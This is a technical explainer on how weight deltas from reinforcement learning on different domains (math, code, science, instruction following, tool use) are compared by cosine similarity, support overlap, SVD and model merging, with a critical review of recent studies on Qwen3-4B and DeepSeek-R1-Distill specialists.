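# Comparing the weight changes that reinforcement learning on math, code and other domains makes to one base model

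## What a weight delta is and how two of them are compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a list of several billion numbers even in a fairly small model. Training changes those numbers. If a developer trains one copy of a model on math problems and another on programming problems, subtracting the original weights from each copy's new weights gives two lists of changes. Researchers compare such lists to find out whether training on different subjects strengthens one general ability to reason or adds separate skills in the same network. The comparison takes little compute because it needs only the saved weights, but it is easy to misread.

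The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers that pass. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used the checking program in place of a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers in older methods. The program compares the final answer to a math problem with a known one, and runs code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used both checks and added a format reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

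Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage" from its reward r:

advantage = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, so the rewards for that question don't change the model. GRPO also caps how much an update can gain from shifting an answer's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference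 model.

### The weight delta

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which every run begins. It may be a raw pretrained model, or one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning on math alone turns θ₀ into θ_math, and reinforcement learning on code alone turns it into θ_code. Each of these specialists has its own weight delta:

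τ_math = θ_math − θ₀ and τ_code = θ_code − θ₀

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) called this difference a task vector, and many later papers use the term. The subtraction is done weight by weight, so the two models must have the same architecture. Adding a delta to θ₀ without scaling it restores the specialist exactly.

### Cosine similarity and its chance level

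A delta is a vector with one entry per weight, in other words an arrow in a space of several billion dimensions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two deltas entry by entry and adds up the results. The length ‖τ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the deltas point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

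Two unrelated deltas will not have a cosine of exactly 0, so a measured cosine should be compared with the size expected by chance. To estimate that size, we can take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d. For a model with 4 billion weights, this is 1/63,000, or about 0.000016.

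The d in this formula should count only the weights where the delta is concentrated. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has a chance level of about 0.00024, fifteen times higher than the whole model's, and a delta with most of its length in a few million weights will behave like one in a few million dimensions. Chance levels are still so low that, with billions of weights, a cosine of 0.001 is far above chance, yet it may correspond to very little common change.

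### What a small cosine leaves room for

Suppose that training on math and training on code both make the same change s, and that each also makes a private change of its own, a for math and b for code:

τ₁ = s + a and τ₂ = s + b

Suppose further that s, a and b are perpendicular to one another and that the two deltas have equal length L. Every cross term in the dot product vanishes, only s · s remains, and

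cos(τ₁, τ₂) = ‖s‖² / L²

The cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. If L is 100 and the cosine is 0.10, the shared part has a squared length of 1,000 out of 10,000, so its length is about 31.6. Even a cosine this small therefore allows a shared part with about 32% of the length. A cosine of 0.00001, near the bottom of the reported range, allows one with about 0.3% of the length.

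Whether a third of the length matters depends on how it changes the model's answers, and length is a poor guide to that. Ilharco and colleagues edited an image classifier that averaged 64.8% across eight tasks. Subtracting a task's own vector cut the average to 19.0%, while a random control vector with the same length in every layer left it at 60.9%. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found that models from eleven fine-tuning tasks did about as well when only the largest 20% of each delta's entries were kept. Neither result comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning, but both make it plausible that a small part of a delta produces most of its effect. If that part is the shared one, two deltas could have a cosine of 0.10 or much less and still share a change that is important to the models' behaviour.

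The assumption that the parts unique to each run are perpendicular can also fail. In a network with two weights, one run might change them by (1, 1) and the other by (1, −1). Both runs change the first weight by the same amount, and this shared change makes up half of each delta's squared length. The cosine is still 0, because the opposite changes to the second weight cancel the first weight's contribution to the dot product.

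A shared part can also have nothing to do with reasoning. If the math run and the code run both reward putting the reasoning between tags, as DeepSeek-R1's training did, both may learn the tags in the same way, which will raise the cosine. Subtracting the wrong checkpoint raises it far more. If two runs start from a fine-tuned model and someone subtracts the pretrained weights, both deltas contain the whole SFT change. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, measured SFT updates that were one to two orders of magnitude longer than those of reinforcement learning. If the SFT change is ten times as long as the reinforcement-learning part, the formula gives a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99, even though the reinforcement-learning parts may be unrelated.

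### Which weights changed

Support overlap measures how many weights both runs changed, regardless of direction. In the two-weight example, the overlap is 100% even though the cosine is 0.

Papers divide the number of weights that both runs changed by different totals, so their percentages are hard to compare. If two runs each change a random 60% of the weights, they will overlap by chance on 36% of all weights. That is 43% of the weights that at least one run changed (the Jaccard index) and 60% of the weights that one given run changed. If the runs change fractions p and q of the weights, the Jaccard index expected by chance is approximately pq / (p + q − pq).

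Rounding in stored weights complicates the count. Training frameworks commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers are roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart at every scale. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a weight there has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. A smaller move rounds back to the old number, and the delta is zero. Many of the moves in reinforcement learning are that small. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test equivalent to comparing the stored numbers bit for bit, and found that RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 19% for SFT. Most of this apparent sparsity went away when they raised the learning rate. They also cite other researchers who found that it mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage.

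So a zero in a stored delta does not prove that training left the weight unchanged. But the lost changes are also missing from the saved model, so they cannot explain its behavior.

Rounding does not explain where the surviving changes fall. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same checkpoint of 1.5 billion weights, one on math, two on code and two on mixtures of domains. In the layer they report, the average Jaccard index was between 0.55 and 0.60 depending on the matrix, while chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. They attribute the excess to the structure of the starting checkpoint, which they say steers changes towards the same positions whatever the training data. When they rotated some attention matrices without changing the network's output, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to the chance level in those layers only. If they are right, any two runs from the same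 checkpoint should have high support overlap, so it is weak evidence for a common skill.

### Singular values, the rank-1 component and LoRA

A language model's weights are arranged in matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Cosine similarity treats the deltas of all these matrices as one long list. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the matrix structure by splitting each matrix's delta into a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction v, one output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value.

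ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The directions in different pieces are perpendicular, and the strengths run from largest to smallest. The number of pieces is the rank. Take a delta with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular values are 4 and 2, and it splits like this:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Singular value | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole delta | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 20 |
| Largest piece | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 16 |
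| Remaining piece | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 4 |

The largest piece is the rank-1 component, which here holds 80% of the squared length. To test such a component alone, Cai and colleagues discard the rest of the delta and scale the component up to the original delta's length, which in this example means multiplying it by √20/4, or about 1.12. They do this for every matrix and report that the result keeps most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

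Two deltas can have a small cosine even when they share their leading directions. If their rank-1 components coincide but hold only a tenth of the squared length, and everything else is unrelated, the cosine is 0.10. The cosine can even be exactly 0 when two deltas use the same two input directions and the same two output directions. This happens if one delta connects the first input to the first output and the second input to the second output, while the other swaps the outputs, with equal weight on every connection. Both deltas then change the same small part of a large matrix. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, raises this as a limitation of his own measurements, citing earlier work in which a small overall cosine occurred with substantial overlap among the leading singular directions.

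Some runs limit the rank from the outset. A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scale. A starts with random numbers and B starts at zero, so the delta also starts at zero. With r = 1 and α = 1, the column B = (2, 2) and the row A = (1, 1) multiply to give the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which are the rank-1 component from the table. The whole delta, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), cannot be produced with r = 1 and needs r = 2. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, an adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

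LoRA raises support overlap but barely changes the chance level of the cosine. The product of B and A generally changes every entry of the matrix, so support overlap between two adapters will be high by construction. For two random rank-1 deltas, the cosine is the product of the cosine between their output directions and the cosine between their input directions. In an m by n matrix, these have typical sizes of 1/√m and 1/√n, which gives 1/√(mn), the same as for a full matrix. This assumes that the adapters start from different random numbers. If both runs begin with the same A and training hardly changes it, they share their input directions from the first step, and the chance level for the 4,096-wide matrix at r = 16 rises from 0.00024 to about 0.004.

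### Three ways to merge specialists

Merging builds one model out of several specialists without further training, which turns the geometry into something one can test on actual problems. For n specialists, three recipes recur:

- Plain averaging takes the mean of the weights, which is the same as θ₀ + (1/n)(τ₁ + … + τₙ).
- Task arithmetic adds up the deltas and scales the sum, θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ), usually with a λ that does well on held-out data.
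- TIES works weight by weight. It trims each delta to its largest entries (often the top 20%) and sets the others to zero, elects the sign with the greater total size, averages the entries that agree with that sign, and adds the result to θ₀ with a scale λ.

Suppose three specialists change one weight by +6, +3 and −1, in some small unit, and all three entries survive trimming. Averaging gives +2.7. Task arithmetic gives +3.2 with λ = 0.4, the value Yadav and colleagues use when they have no held-out data. TIES drops the −1 and gives +4.5 at λ = 1. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES for this situation, because entries with opposite signs offset each other in a plain average, which can nearly erase a change that mattered to one task.

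If s is the shared part of two deltas and a and b are their private parts, the average of s + a and s + b is s + a/2 + b/2, which keeps the shared change at full strength and halves each private change. Adding the deltas with λ = 1 gives 2s + a + b, which doubles the shared change and keeps the private changes at full strength. Merging by averaging and merging by adding may therefore succeed for opposite reasons.

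### One shared change or several separate ones

The experiments bear on two competing accounts of what reinforcement learning does to a model. In the first, training on any subject with checkable answers strengthens a single reasoning ability, which math, code and logic all exercise, and s is the part of the delta that produces the gains. In the second, training on each subject produces its own change, a or b, and s is negligible or affects only minor things such as the answer format.

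If the change is shared, the cosine between a math run and a code run should be well above chance and not far below the cosine between two separate math runs. Averaging the deltas should work well because it leaves s intact, while adding whole deltas should overshoot, more so with each additional specialist. Gains should also transfer, meaning that a run improves the model on domains it did not train on. The math specialist should improve at code and logic, perhaps nearly as much as the specialists for those domains.

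If the changes are separate, the cosine should stay near the chance level. Adding the deltas at close to full strength should produce a model with every specialist's gain. Averaging n deltas reduces each to 1/n of its strength, so the resulting model should lose some of those gains. The math specialist should improve at math and little else.

Ilharco and colleagues found much of the second pattern in image classifiers with ordinary supervised training. Their deltas were mostly close to perpendicular, and models built by adding two of them kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The largest cosines were between related tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing street-number digits. They speculated that perpendicular deltas add well because they interfere little. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues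 prove that if a model allocates distinct internal features to different tasks, the tasks combine without interference, and that the same allocation makes the weight vectors perpendicular.

The proof assumes separate features and derives clean merging, with perpendicular weight changes as a by-product. It does not show that perpendicular weight changes imply separate features. A network can usually produce the same behaviour with many different weight settings, so two runs could strengthen one ability along unrelated directions. Even two runs on the same math problems might produce nearly perpendicular changes. A low cosine between the math and code changes is therefore little evidence of separate features unless the cosine between runs on the same data has also been measured.

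Transfer is the more direct test, since it concerns what the model can do, but the results can be hard to interpret. It isn't always clear where a domain stops. DeepSeekMath trained on questions from two math benchmarks and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including other sets of math problems, and a gain on those is very different from a gain on code. It can also be unclear what has improved. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The researchers concluded that it had made the model choose correct answers more reliably rather than given it new abilities. That reliability could plausibly carry over from math to code. This would count as transfer and favour the shared reading, though what the domains had in common might be closer to consistency than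 to reasoning.

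## Five specialists trained from one Qwen3-4B checkpoint

In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in five domains from one checkpoint and compared them on all the measures above (scores outside their own domain, support overlap, cosine similarity and merging). The team, from Samsung Research in Beijing and Peking University, first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model of about 4 billion weights, on 14 million example answers. About 31% of these were chat, 28% code, 21% math and 16% science. Every specialist started from this fine-tuned model, so all five had been trained on examples from most of the domains before any reinforcement learning.

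The five specialists started from this checkpoint, and each trained with GRPO for 400 steps on math, coding, science, instruction following or tool use. Each step used 128 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, and every run used the same constant learning rate of 0.000002. Math and coding answers were checked in the usual ways, and a program checked whether instruction-following answers met the stated constraints. The tool-use model trained in an interactive environment. A sixth run trained one model on a random mixture of all five domains for 1,000 steps.

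An earlier version of the paper had four specialists, with none for tool use, and trained each for only 200 steps. The starting checkpoints scored differently in the two versions (51.27% and 55.92% on the same coding test), so scores can't be mixed across versions, but patterns within each version are still informative.

### Gains outside the trained domain

Training on math alone raised the score on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming-contest problems, from 55.92% to 59.59%. Training on coding alone raised the score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, from 56.04% to 61.61%. These are clearer cases of transfer than DeepSeekMath's gains on further math benchmarks, because each model was tested outside the domain it was trained on. Both gains are modest, though, and the one on AIME'24 is equivalent to fewer than two problems. Wang and colleagues averaged over repeated attempts,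 which reduces the randomness in each problem's score but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

In the earlier version, every specialist improved on the starting checkpoint in both math and coding:

| Model (earlier version) | AIME'24 (math) | LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 54.90 | 51.27 | 46.09 | 38.44 |
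| Math specialist | 71.51 | 56.99 | 56.82 | 40.14 |
| Coding specialist | 60.78 | 59.40 | 49.12 | 39.80 |
| Science specialist | 63.65 | 58.75 | 56.19 | 38.10 |
| Instruction specialist | 64.06 | 59.09 | 49.37 | 56.12 |

The math specialist gained slightly more on the science test than the science specialist did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the test may depend more on logical reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. If so, the result reflects overlap between the two domains more than transfer from math to science.

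The instruction-following run complicates the idea of a shared reasoning ability. Its rewards depend on whether an answer obeys constraints, yet it added 9.2 points on AIME'24, more than the coding run (5.9) or the science run (8.8). On LiveCodeBench v5 it added 7.8 points, almost as much as the coding run's 8.1. Obeying several constraints at once may take reasoning too. Or all four runs may have fixed simpler problems, such as answers that ran past the length limit or ended without a usable result. Any reward that requires a complete, checkable answer would discourage those failures and so raise scores on both math and code. The benchmark scores can't separate these explanations, but counting how many of the starting checkpoint's wrong answers were unfinished or badly formatted would help.

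There was almost no transfer in the other direction. The instruction specialist gained 17.7 points on IFBench, while the other three changed by between −0.3 and +1.7 points. So instruction training apparently made at least one change that the reasoning runs did not, in addition to whatever changes helped with math and code.

The coding results also depend on the edition of LiveCodeBench. The math specialist gained 5.7 points on v5 but only 0.3 on v6, where the coding specialist gained only 2.0. The transfer from math to code is probably real, because it also appears in the five-domain version, but its size is uncertain.

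### The same weights change whatever the domain

If these gains come from a common change, it might be found first in the weights that several runs altered. Wang and colleagues compared the sets of weights changed in each pair of domains and found a Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.48 for every pair, where chance would give 0.18. The chance figure implies that each run changed about 30% of the weights. In any pair, then, each run changed about 62% to 65% of the weights that the other changed.

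The support overlap is well above chance, but it varies surprisingly little between pairs. Math and coding overlap about as much as math and tool use, even though math is more similar to coding on almost any view of reasoning. If support overlap measured a shared reasoning ability, the reasoning pairs should overlap more than the others. A more natural explanation is that the starting checkpoint determines most of the overlap, as Zhu and colleagues suggested for their own models.

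An earlier experiment supports this. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured overlap while changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. They then changed only the training data, and finally the seed, data and algorithm together. The first two comparisons used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and does not sample new ones. The third compared DPO with PRIME, which samples answers during training as GRPO does. They report the overlap as a share of each run's changed weights, and converting their figures to the Jaccard index gives:

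| What differed between the runs | Weights changed by each run | Jaccard index | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 36.7% and 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Domain (Wang and colleagues) | about 30% each | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.18 |

Two runs on identical data overlapped no more than the Qwen experiment's math and tool-use runs did. The models, algorithms and counting rules differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the index also depends on how many weights each run changed. One way to allow for that number is to correlate the two runs' lists of changed and unchanged weights. The correlation is 0.38 when the seed changes, 0.26 when the data changes and 0.33 when everything changes. For the Qwen specialists it is about 0.45 to 0.49. Training data may have some influence, but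 runs with little in common beyond their starting checkpoint still overlap a good deal.

Mukherjee and colleagues go further and suggest that a pretrained model contains a partly transferable "subnetwork", a subset of weights that reinforcement learning tends to use under many training conditions. When they froze every weight outside the subset that a run had changed and trained again on the same data, the new model did as well as the original or better, so those weights were sufficient for that run's gains. The result doesn't show whether another run that changed the same weights learned the same thing, because support overlap ignores the direction of the changes.

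Rounding alone could explain much of the overlap in which weights the specialists changed, because a small update changes a weight's stored bfloat16 value only if the weight is itself small. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that a single step at a learning rate of 0.000003 typically changes the stored value only for weights smaller than about 0.0008. *AuroraRL* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family as the one used here, and found that most weights lie between 0.001 and 0.1, while most one-step updates lie between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Only 1.27% of the weights updated in a step had a different value after rounding to bfloat16.

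Small updates can still add up over a run, because training commonly keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds only the version that generates answers. After 400 steps of 0.000001 each, a weight is typically about 0.00002 from where it began if the steps have random signs, and 0.0004 away if they all go in one direction. A weight of 0.005 needs to move only about 0.000015 to change its rounded value, so it will usually change in either case. A weight of 0.05 needs to move about 0.00012, so it will change only if training pushes it fairly consistently in one direction. Two runs on unrelated data should therefore appear to change many of the same small weights, even if neither run pushed them in a consistent direction.

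Measurements at several precisions fit this account. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares number formats across five reinforcement-learning settings for a 30-billion-parameter model. Few weights stay unchanged between steps in 32-bit storage, many do in bfloat16, and even more do in an 8-bit format. Rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Zhu and colleagues could remove the excess overlap by rotating some of the starting weights. But rounding means that a weight's starting size partly determines whether it counts as changed.

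The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Tightening this tolerance to 0.000001 cut the unchanged share from 80.8% to 53.2% for one of their models, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for a GRPO-trained math model. Zhu and colleagues consider any fixed tolerance unreliable in bfloat16 because the gaps between the numbers it can represent are uneven.

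Support overlap also counts a weight that moved by one rounding gap the same as a weight that moved a hundred times as far. *A Local Perturbation Theory for Cross-Domain Interference and Recovery in Multi-Domain RL* (Yang, Ding and Xiong) reports weak overlap among the neurons that single-domain training changed most, across domains that included math, code, question answering and creative writing. Overlap among all changed weights can still be high, but overlap among the most-changed neurons is probably closer to what people mean when they ask whether two domains use the same parts of the model.

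### Cosines on the shared weights

Cosine similarity could reveal a distinction that support overlap misses. Wang and colleagues found modestly positive cosines between domains, with higher values among math, coding and science than for pairs with instruction following or tool use, as a shared reasoning change would predict. But they compared only the weights that both runs had changed, and they projected those changes down to 256 dimensions first. Both choices affect what the cosines mean.

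The effect of the first choice is easy to work out. Wherever only one run changed a weight, the other delta has a zero, and the product of the two entries is zero. Removing these weights leaves the dot product exactly as it was but makes both deltas shorter. If f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of each delta's squared length that lie on the shared weights, then

cosine on shared weights = cosine on whole deltas / √(f₁ f₂)

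The reported cosines have the same sign as the whole-delta cosines and are at least as large in magnitude. If all changes were the same size, f would equal the overlap of 62% to 65%, and the reported cosines would be about 1.5 to 1.6 times the whole-delta values. This factor is closer to 1 if the shared weights moved further than the others, and larger if they are mainly small weights that moved a short way, as the rounding argument suggests. With f = 0.3 for both runs, a whole-delta cosine of 0.03 would be reported as 0.10.

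Random projection replaces a long list of entries with 256 numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the entries. The cosine between two of these short lists estimates the cosine between the long ones. The estimate is right on average, so projection does not create similarity, but it does add noise with a typical size of 1/√256, or about 0.06. A true cosine of 0.05 could easily be estimated as anything from −0.07 to 0.17.

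Without projection, a matrix of 10 million entries, a fifth of them shared, has a chance level of about 0.0007. Projecting to 256 dimensions makes the noise about 85 times as large. Wang and colleagues averaged over matrices of the same type, which removes some of that noise. If the noise in each matrix is independent, averaging the four attention matrices of a single layer would reduce it to about 0.03, and averaging all the attention matrices in the model's 36 layers would reduce it to about 0.005. At that level, even quite small differences between pairs would be meaningful. The strength of the evidence from the higher reasoning cosines therefore depends on how many matrices each average includes.

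The ten pairs come from only five deltas, so they are not ten independent confirmations either. An accident in the math run would affect all four pairs that include the math delta.

If the cosines are positive, a shared change in reasoning is only one possible cause. Another is a shared answer format, since Wang and colleagues rewarded separating the reasoning from the final answer. They also used the same weight decay in every run, which pulls weights slightly towards zero whatever the data. Over 400 steps at their settings, it shrinks each weight by only about 0.008%, so it probably contributed very little. Neither the answer format nor the weight decay explains why the reasoning pairs would be closer than the others, if that difference is larger than the noise.

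Wang and colleagues released the checkpoints in bfloat16 on 7 September 2026, which should make it possible to settle the measurement part of this. Anyone can now subtract the starting weights from each checkpoint and compute the cosines between the whole deltas, without masking or projection. This is a small calculation for a model of this size.

### What merging keeps and what it loses

Merging tests the deltas on actual problems. The earlier version gives the most detailed comparison of methods, all of them applied to the same four specialists, with joint training alongside:

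| Model (earlier version) | AIME'24 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 66.72 | 60.35 | 53.03 | 39.80 | 55.86 |
| Task arithmetic | 74.27 | 50.58 | 55.56 | 58.16 | 57.85 |
| TIES | 71.67 | 57.80 | 56.19 | 53.74 | 59.41 |
| Distillation | 71.41 | 57.50 | 56.82 | 54.08 | 59.26 |
| Joint training | 73.85 | 59.77 | 53.66 | 55.78 | 59.99 |

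Distillation here means training the starting checkpoint to match each specialist's predictions on questions from that specialist's domain. It did about as well as TIES but needed extra training. Three other methods of directly merging the weights had average scores between 58.87 and 59.00.

Plain averaging kept all of the coding gain and about 71% of the math specialist's gain on AIME'24, but only 8% of the instruction specialist's gain on IFBench. At first sight, this is consistent with math, coding and science sharing a change that averaging preserves, while instruction following has its own change, which averaging cut to a quarter of its size.

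A simpler explanation is that each delta at quarter strength produces a quarter of its usual gain on every test, and that the four contributions add up. The averaged model should then gain the mean of the four specialists' gains, which is 10.1 points on AIME'24, 7.3 on LiveCodeBench v5 and 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond. It actually gained 11.8, 9.1 and 6.9. The averaged model did well at math largely because all four specialists had improved at math, and this would follow whether their deltas pointed in the same direction or in four unrelated ones. So the good result from averaging is mostly what the transfer scores would already predict. On IFBench the same calculation predicts a gain of 5.1 points, but the model gained only 1.4, which suggests that the instruction-following change stops working when it is scaled down too far.

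Task arithmetic shows a different pattern. It had the highest scores in the table on AIME'24 and IFBench, beating even the instruction specialist on IFBench. But its coding score fell below the starting checkpoint's, with a drop from 53.43 to 45.14 on LiveCodeBench v6. Overshooting a shared change could cause such damage, but if a general reasoning change had overshot, math should have suffered too, so the result looks more like interference specific to code.

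TIES mostly avoided both problems, and weight merging still worked with five domains. The merged model averaged 73.05 on four tests covering math, coding, science and instruction following, against 72.89 for joint training and 71.91 for distillation. It scored 81.15 on AIME'24 and 60.84 on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 73.80 and 54.20 for the official Qwen3-4B model in thinking mode. The results are more interesting because the specialists weren't weak models with easy gains left to find.

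The comparison between merging and joint training used unequal training budgets. In the five-domain version, each specialist trained for 400 steps, or 2,000 in total, while the joint model trained for 1,000, or about 200 per domain. Joint training did nearly as well with half the practice in each domain, which is some evidence that practice in one domain substitutes for practice in another. The same result would occur if most of the specialists' gains came in their first 200 steps. The earlier version reported that the joint run used 33.2% of the specialists' total GPU hours, but at least half of that saving came from training for fewer steps, 400 against 800.

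Multi-domain models with similar average scores also differed in which problems they solved. Wang and colleagues listed the test problems that each multi-domain model solved but the starting checkpoint did not, and compared these lists with the specialists' newly solved problems. In most domains, the merged model's list was closer to the specialists' than the joint model's list was. Agreement was highest in math for all the methods.

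Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers after reading the full reasoning. The starting checkpoint scored 83.3 on average and the merged model 82.3, but the joint model scored only 58.1. Among the specialists, tool-use training raised the score to 91.1, while training on math, coding or instruction following lowered it to between 77 and 79. They interpret the joint model's drop as a sign of interference between domains during training. The training runs all improved ordinary test scores but had quite different effects on this ability, which is hard to explain if they all made the same change to the model.

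### Policy neighbourhoods

Some pairs of specialists merge better than others. Wang and colleagues merged the specialists in pairs with TIES. On a test of calling software functions, the tool-use specialist scored 59.14 alone, 62.28 when merged with coding, 61.46 with math and 60.40 with instruction following. Merging it with science lowered the score slightly, to 58.80. The support overlaps can't explain these differences because they are almost identical for every pair.

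The explanation they propose concerns the models' predictions and leaves the weights aside. They use the KL divergence, which measures how far one model's predicted probabilities depart from another's and is zero when the two agree exactly. For questions in domain A, they call specialist B a "policy neighbour" of specialist A if B's divergence from the merged model is below a threshold:

KL(B ‖ merged) < KL(A ‖ merged) + 0.02

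In other words, B must be no more than 0.02 further from the merged model than A's own specialist is. They report that, with this threshold, merging with a neighbour can improve performance in domain A, while merging with a non-neighbour does not.

Coding is a neighbour of math on math questions, but math is not a neighbour of coding on coding questions. Measuring predictions separately in each domain has the advantage of showing this asymmetry, which a cosine or Jaccard index cannot express because it has the same value in both directions.

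The evidence for the rule is thin. By the paper's count, 13 of the 20 ordered pairs are neighbours, including all four partners of science and all four partners of instruction following. For instruction following, merging with any partner raised the IFEval score by 1.7 to 3.0 points and lowered the IFBench score by about 0.7. That decrease is only two prompts if IFBench has 294, as the reported percentages imply, but the rule predicts improvement, and the score fell with all four partners. Merging science with tool use likewise raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 2.0 points and lowered the score on the other science test by 0.4.

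Wang and colleagues report that the pattern emerges when they set the margin at 0.02, and they acknowledge that the right choice may be more complicated and needs further work. A margin chosen after seeing the merging results will fit those results better than it fits new ones, so the rule needs to be tested on another set of specialists with the margin fixed beforehand. The rule may also just be detecting transfer between domains. The merged model is good at domain A, so a specialist that makes similar predictions there is probably good at domain A too, and such a specialist could be expected to make a helpful partner.

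## Math, science, code and logic runs with almost perpendicular updates

Wang and colleagues measured a subset of the weights and found modestly positive cosines between their specialists. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report an average cosine of only about 0.00001 between specialists in math, science, code and logic. (A different Zhu team wrote *The Path Not Taken*.) Zhu, Jin and colleagues argue that skills learned by reinforcement learning can coexist in one model because the updates for different domains are almost perpendicular, while SFT updates overlap and damage one another.

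Their main starting checkpoint was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of about 1.5 billion weights already trained with SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. For each domain, they trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT. The GRPO runs sampled 16 answers per question, of up to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) each, with a learning rate of 0.000003 and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. The training questions came from public math and code collections, a science set, and "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the solver deduces from the characters' statements who is lying. The SFT runs trained on solutions written by teacher models, with math and code examples from different collections than the GRPO runs used. Their learning rate was 0.00001. The transfer experiments used LoRA adapters of rank 64, while the main merging experiments trained all the weights.

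### Which vectors the cosines compare

The paper gives cosines for both weight deltas and score functions. A score function is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely.

| Measurement | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight delta | 7.4 | about 0.03 |
| Cosine between weight deltas of two domains | 0.1 to 1 in size | about 0.00001 |
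| Length of the score function | about 7.1 | about 0.1 |
| Length of its deviation from the group average | not given | about 0.01 |
| Cosine between score functions of two domains | about 0.1 | about 0.001 |

The 0.00001 figure is the cosine between the weight deltas, and the cosine between the score functions is about a hundred times larger. Neither is the cosine between two GRPO gradients, each of which combines many score functions weighted by their advantages.

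With 1.5 billion weights, the cosine between two unrelated deltas is typically about 0.000026, positive or negative. Four specialists form six pairs, and the signed average of six such random cosines is typically about 0.00001 in magnitude. The reported figure is therefore about what unrelated deltas would give and can't be distinguished from zero.

It is less clear which weights the figure covers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that about 20% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001. If this means 20% of 1.5 billion weights, the weight change must have a length of at least 0.17, but they report 0.03. The lengths, and perhaps the cosines, may be averages over separate matrices or cover only the adapters. Either would raise the chance level for a single comparison, so the cosine would be no easier to distinguish from zero.

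The SFT cosines are far above chance, but they don't necessarily reflect reasoning. All four SFT runs imitated long solutions written by other models, so a common writing style could have aligned their deltas. The math and code deltas even pointed in opposite directions. The higher SFT learning rate also partly explains the difference in how many weights changed, since *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* identifies the learning rate as the main control on that number. But a threefold difference in learning rate is unlikely to account for a 250-fold difference in delta length.

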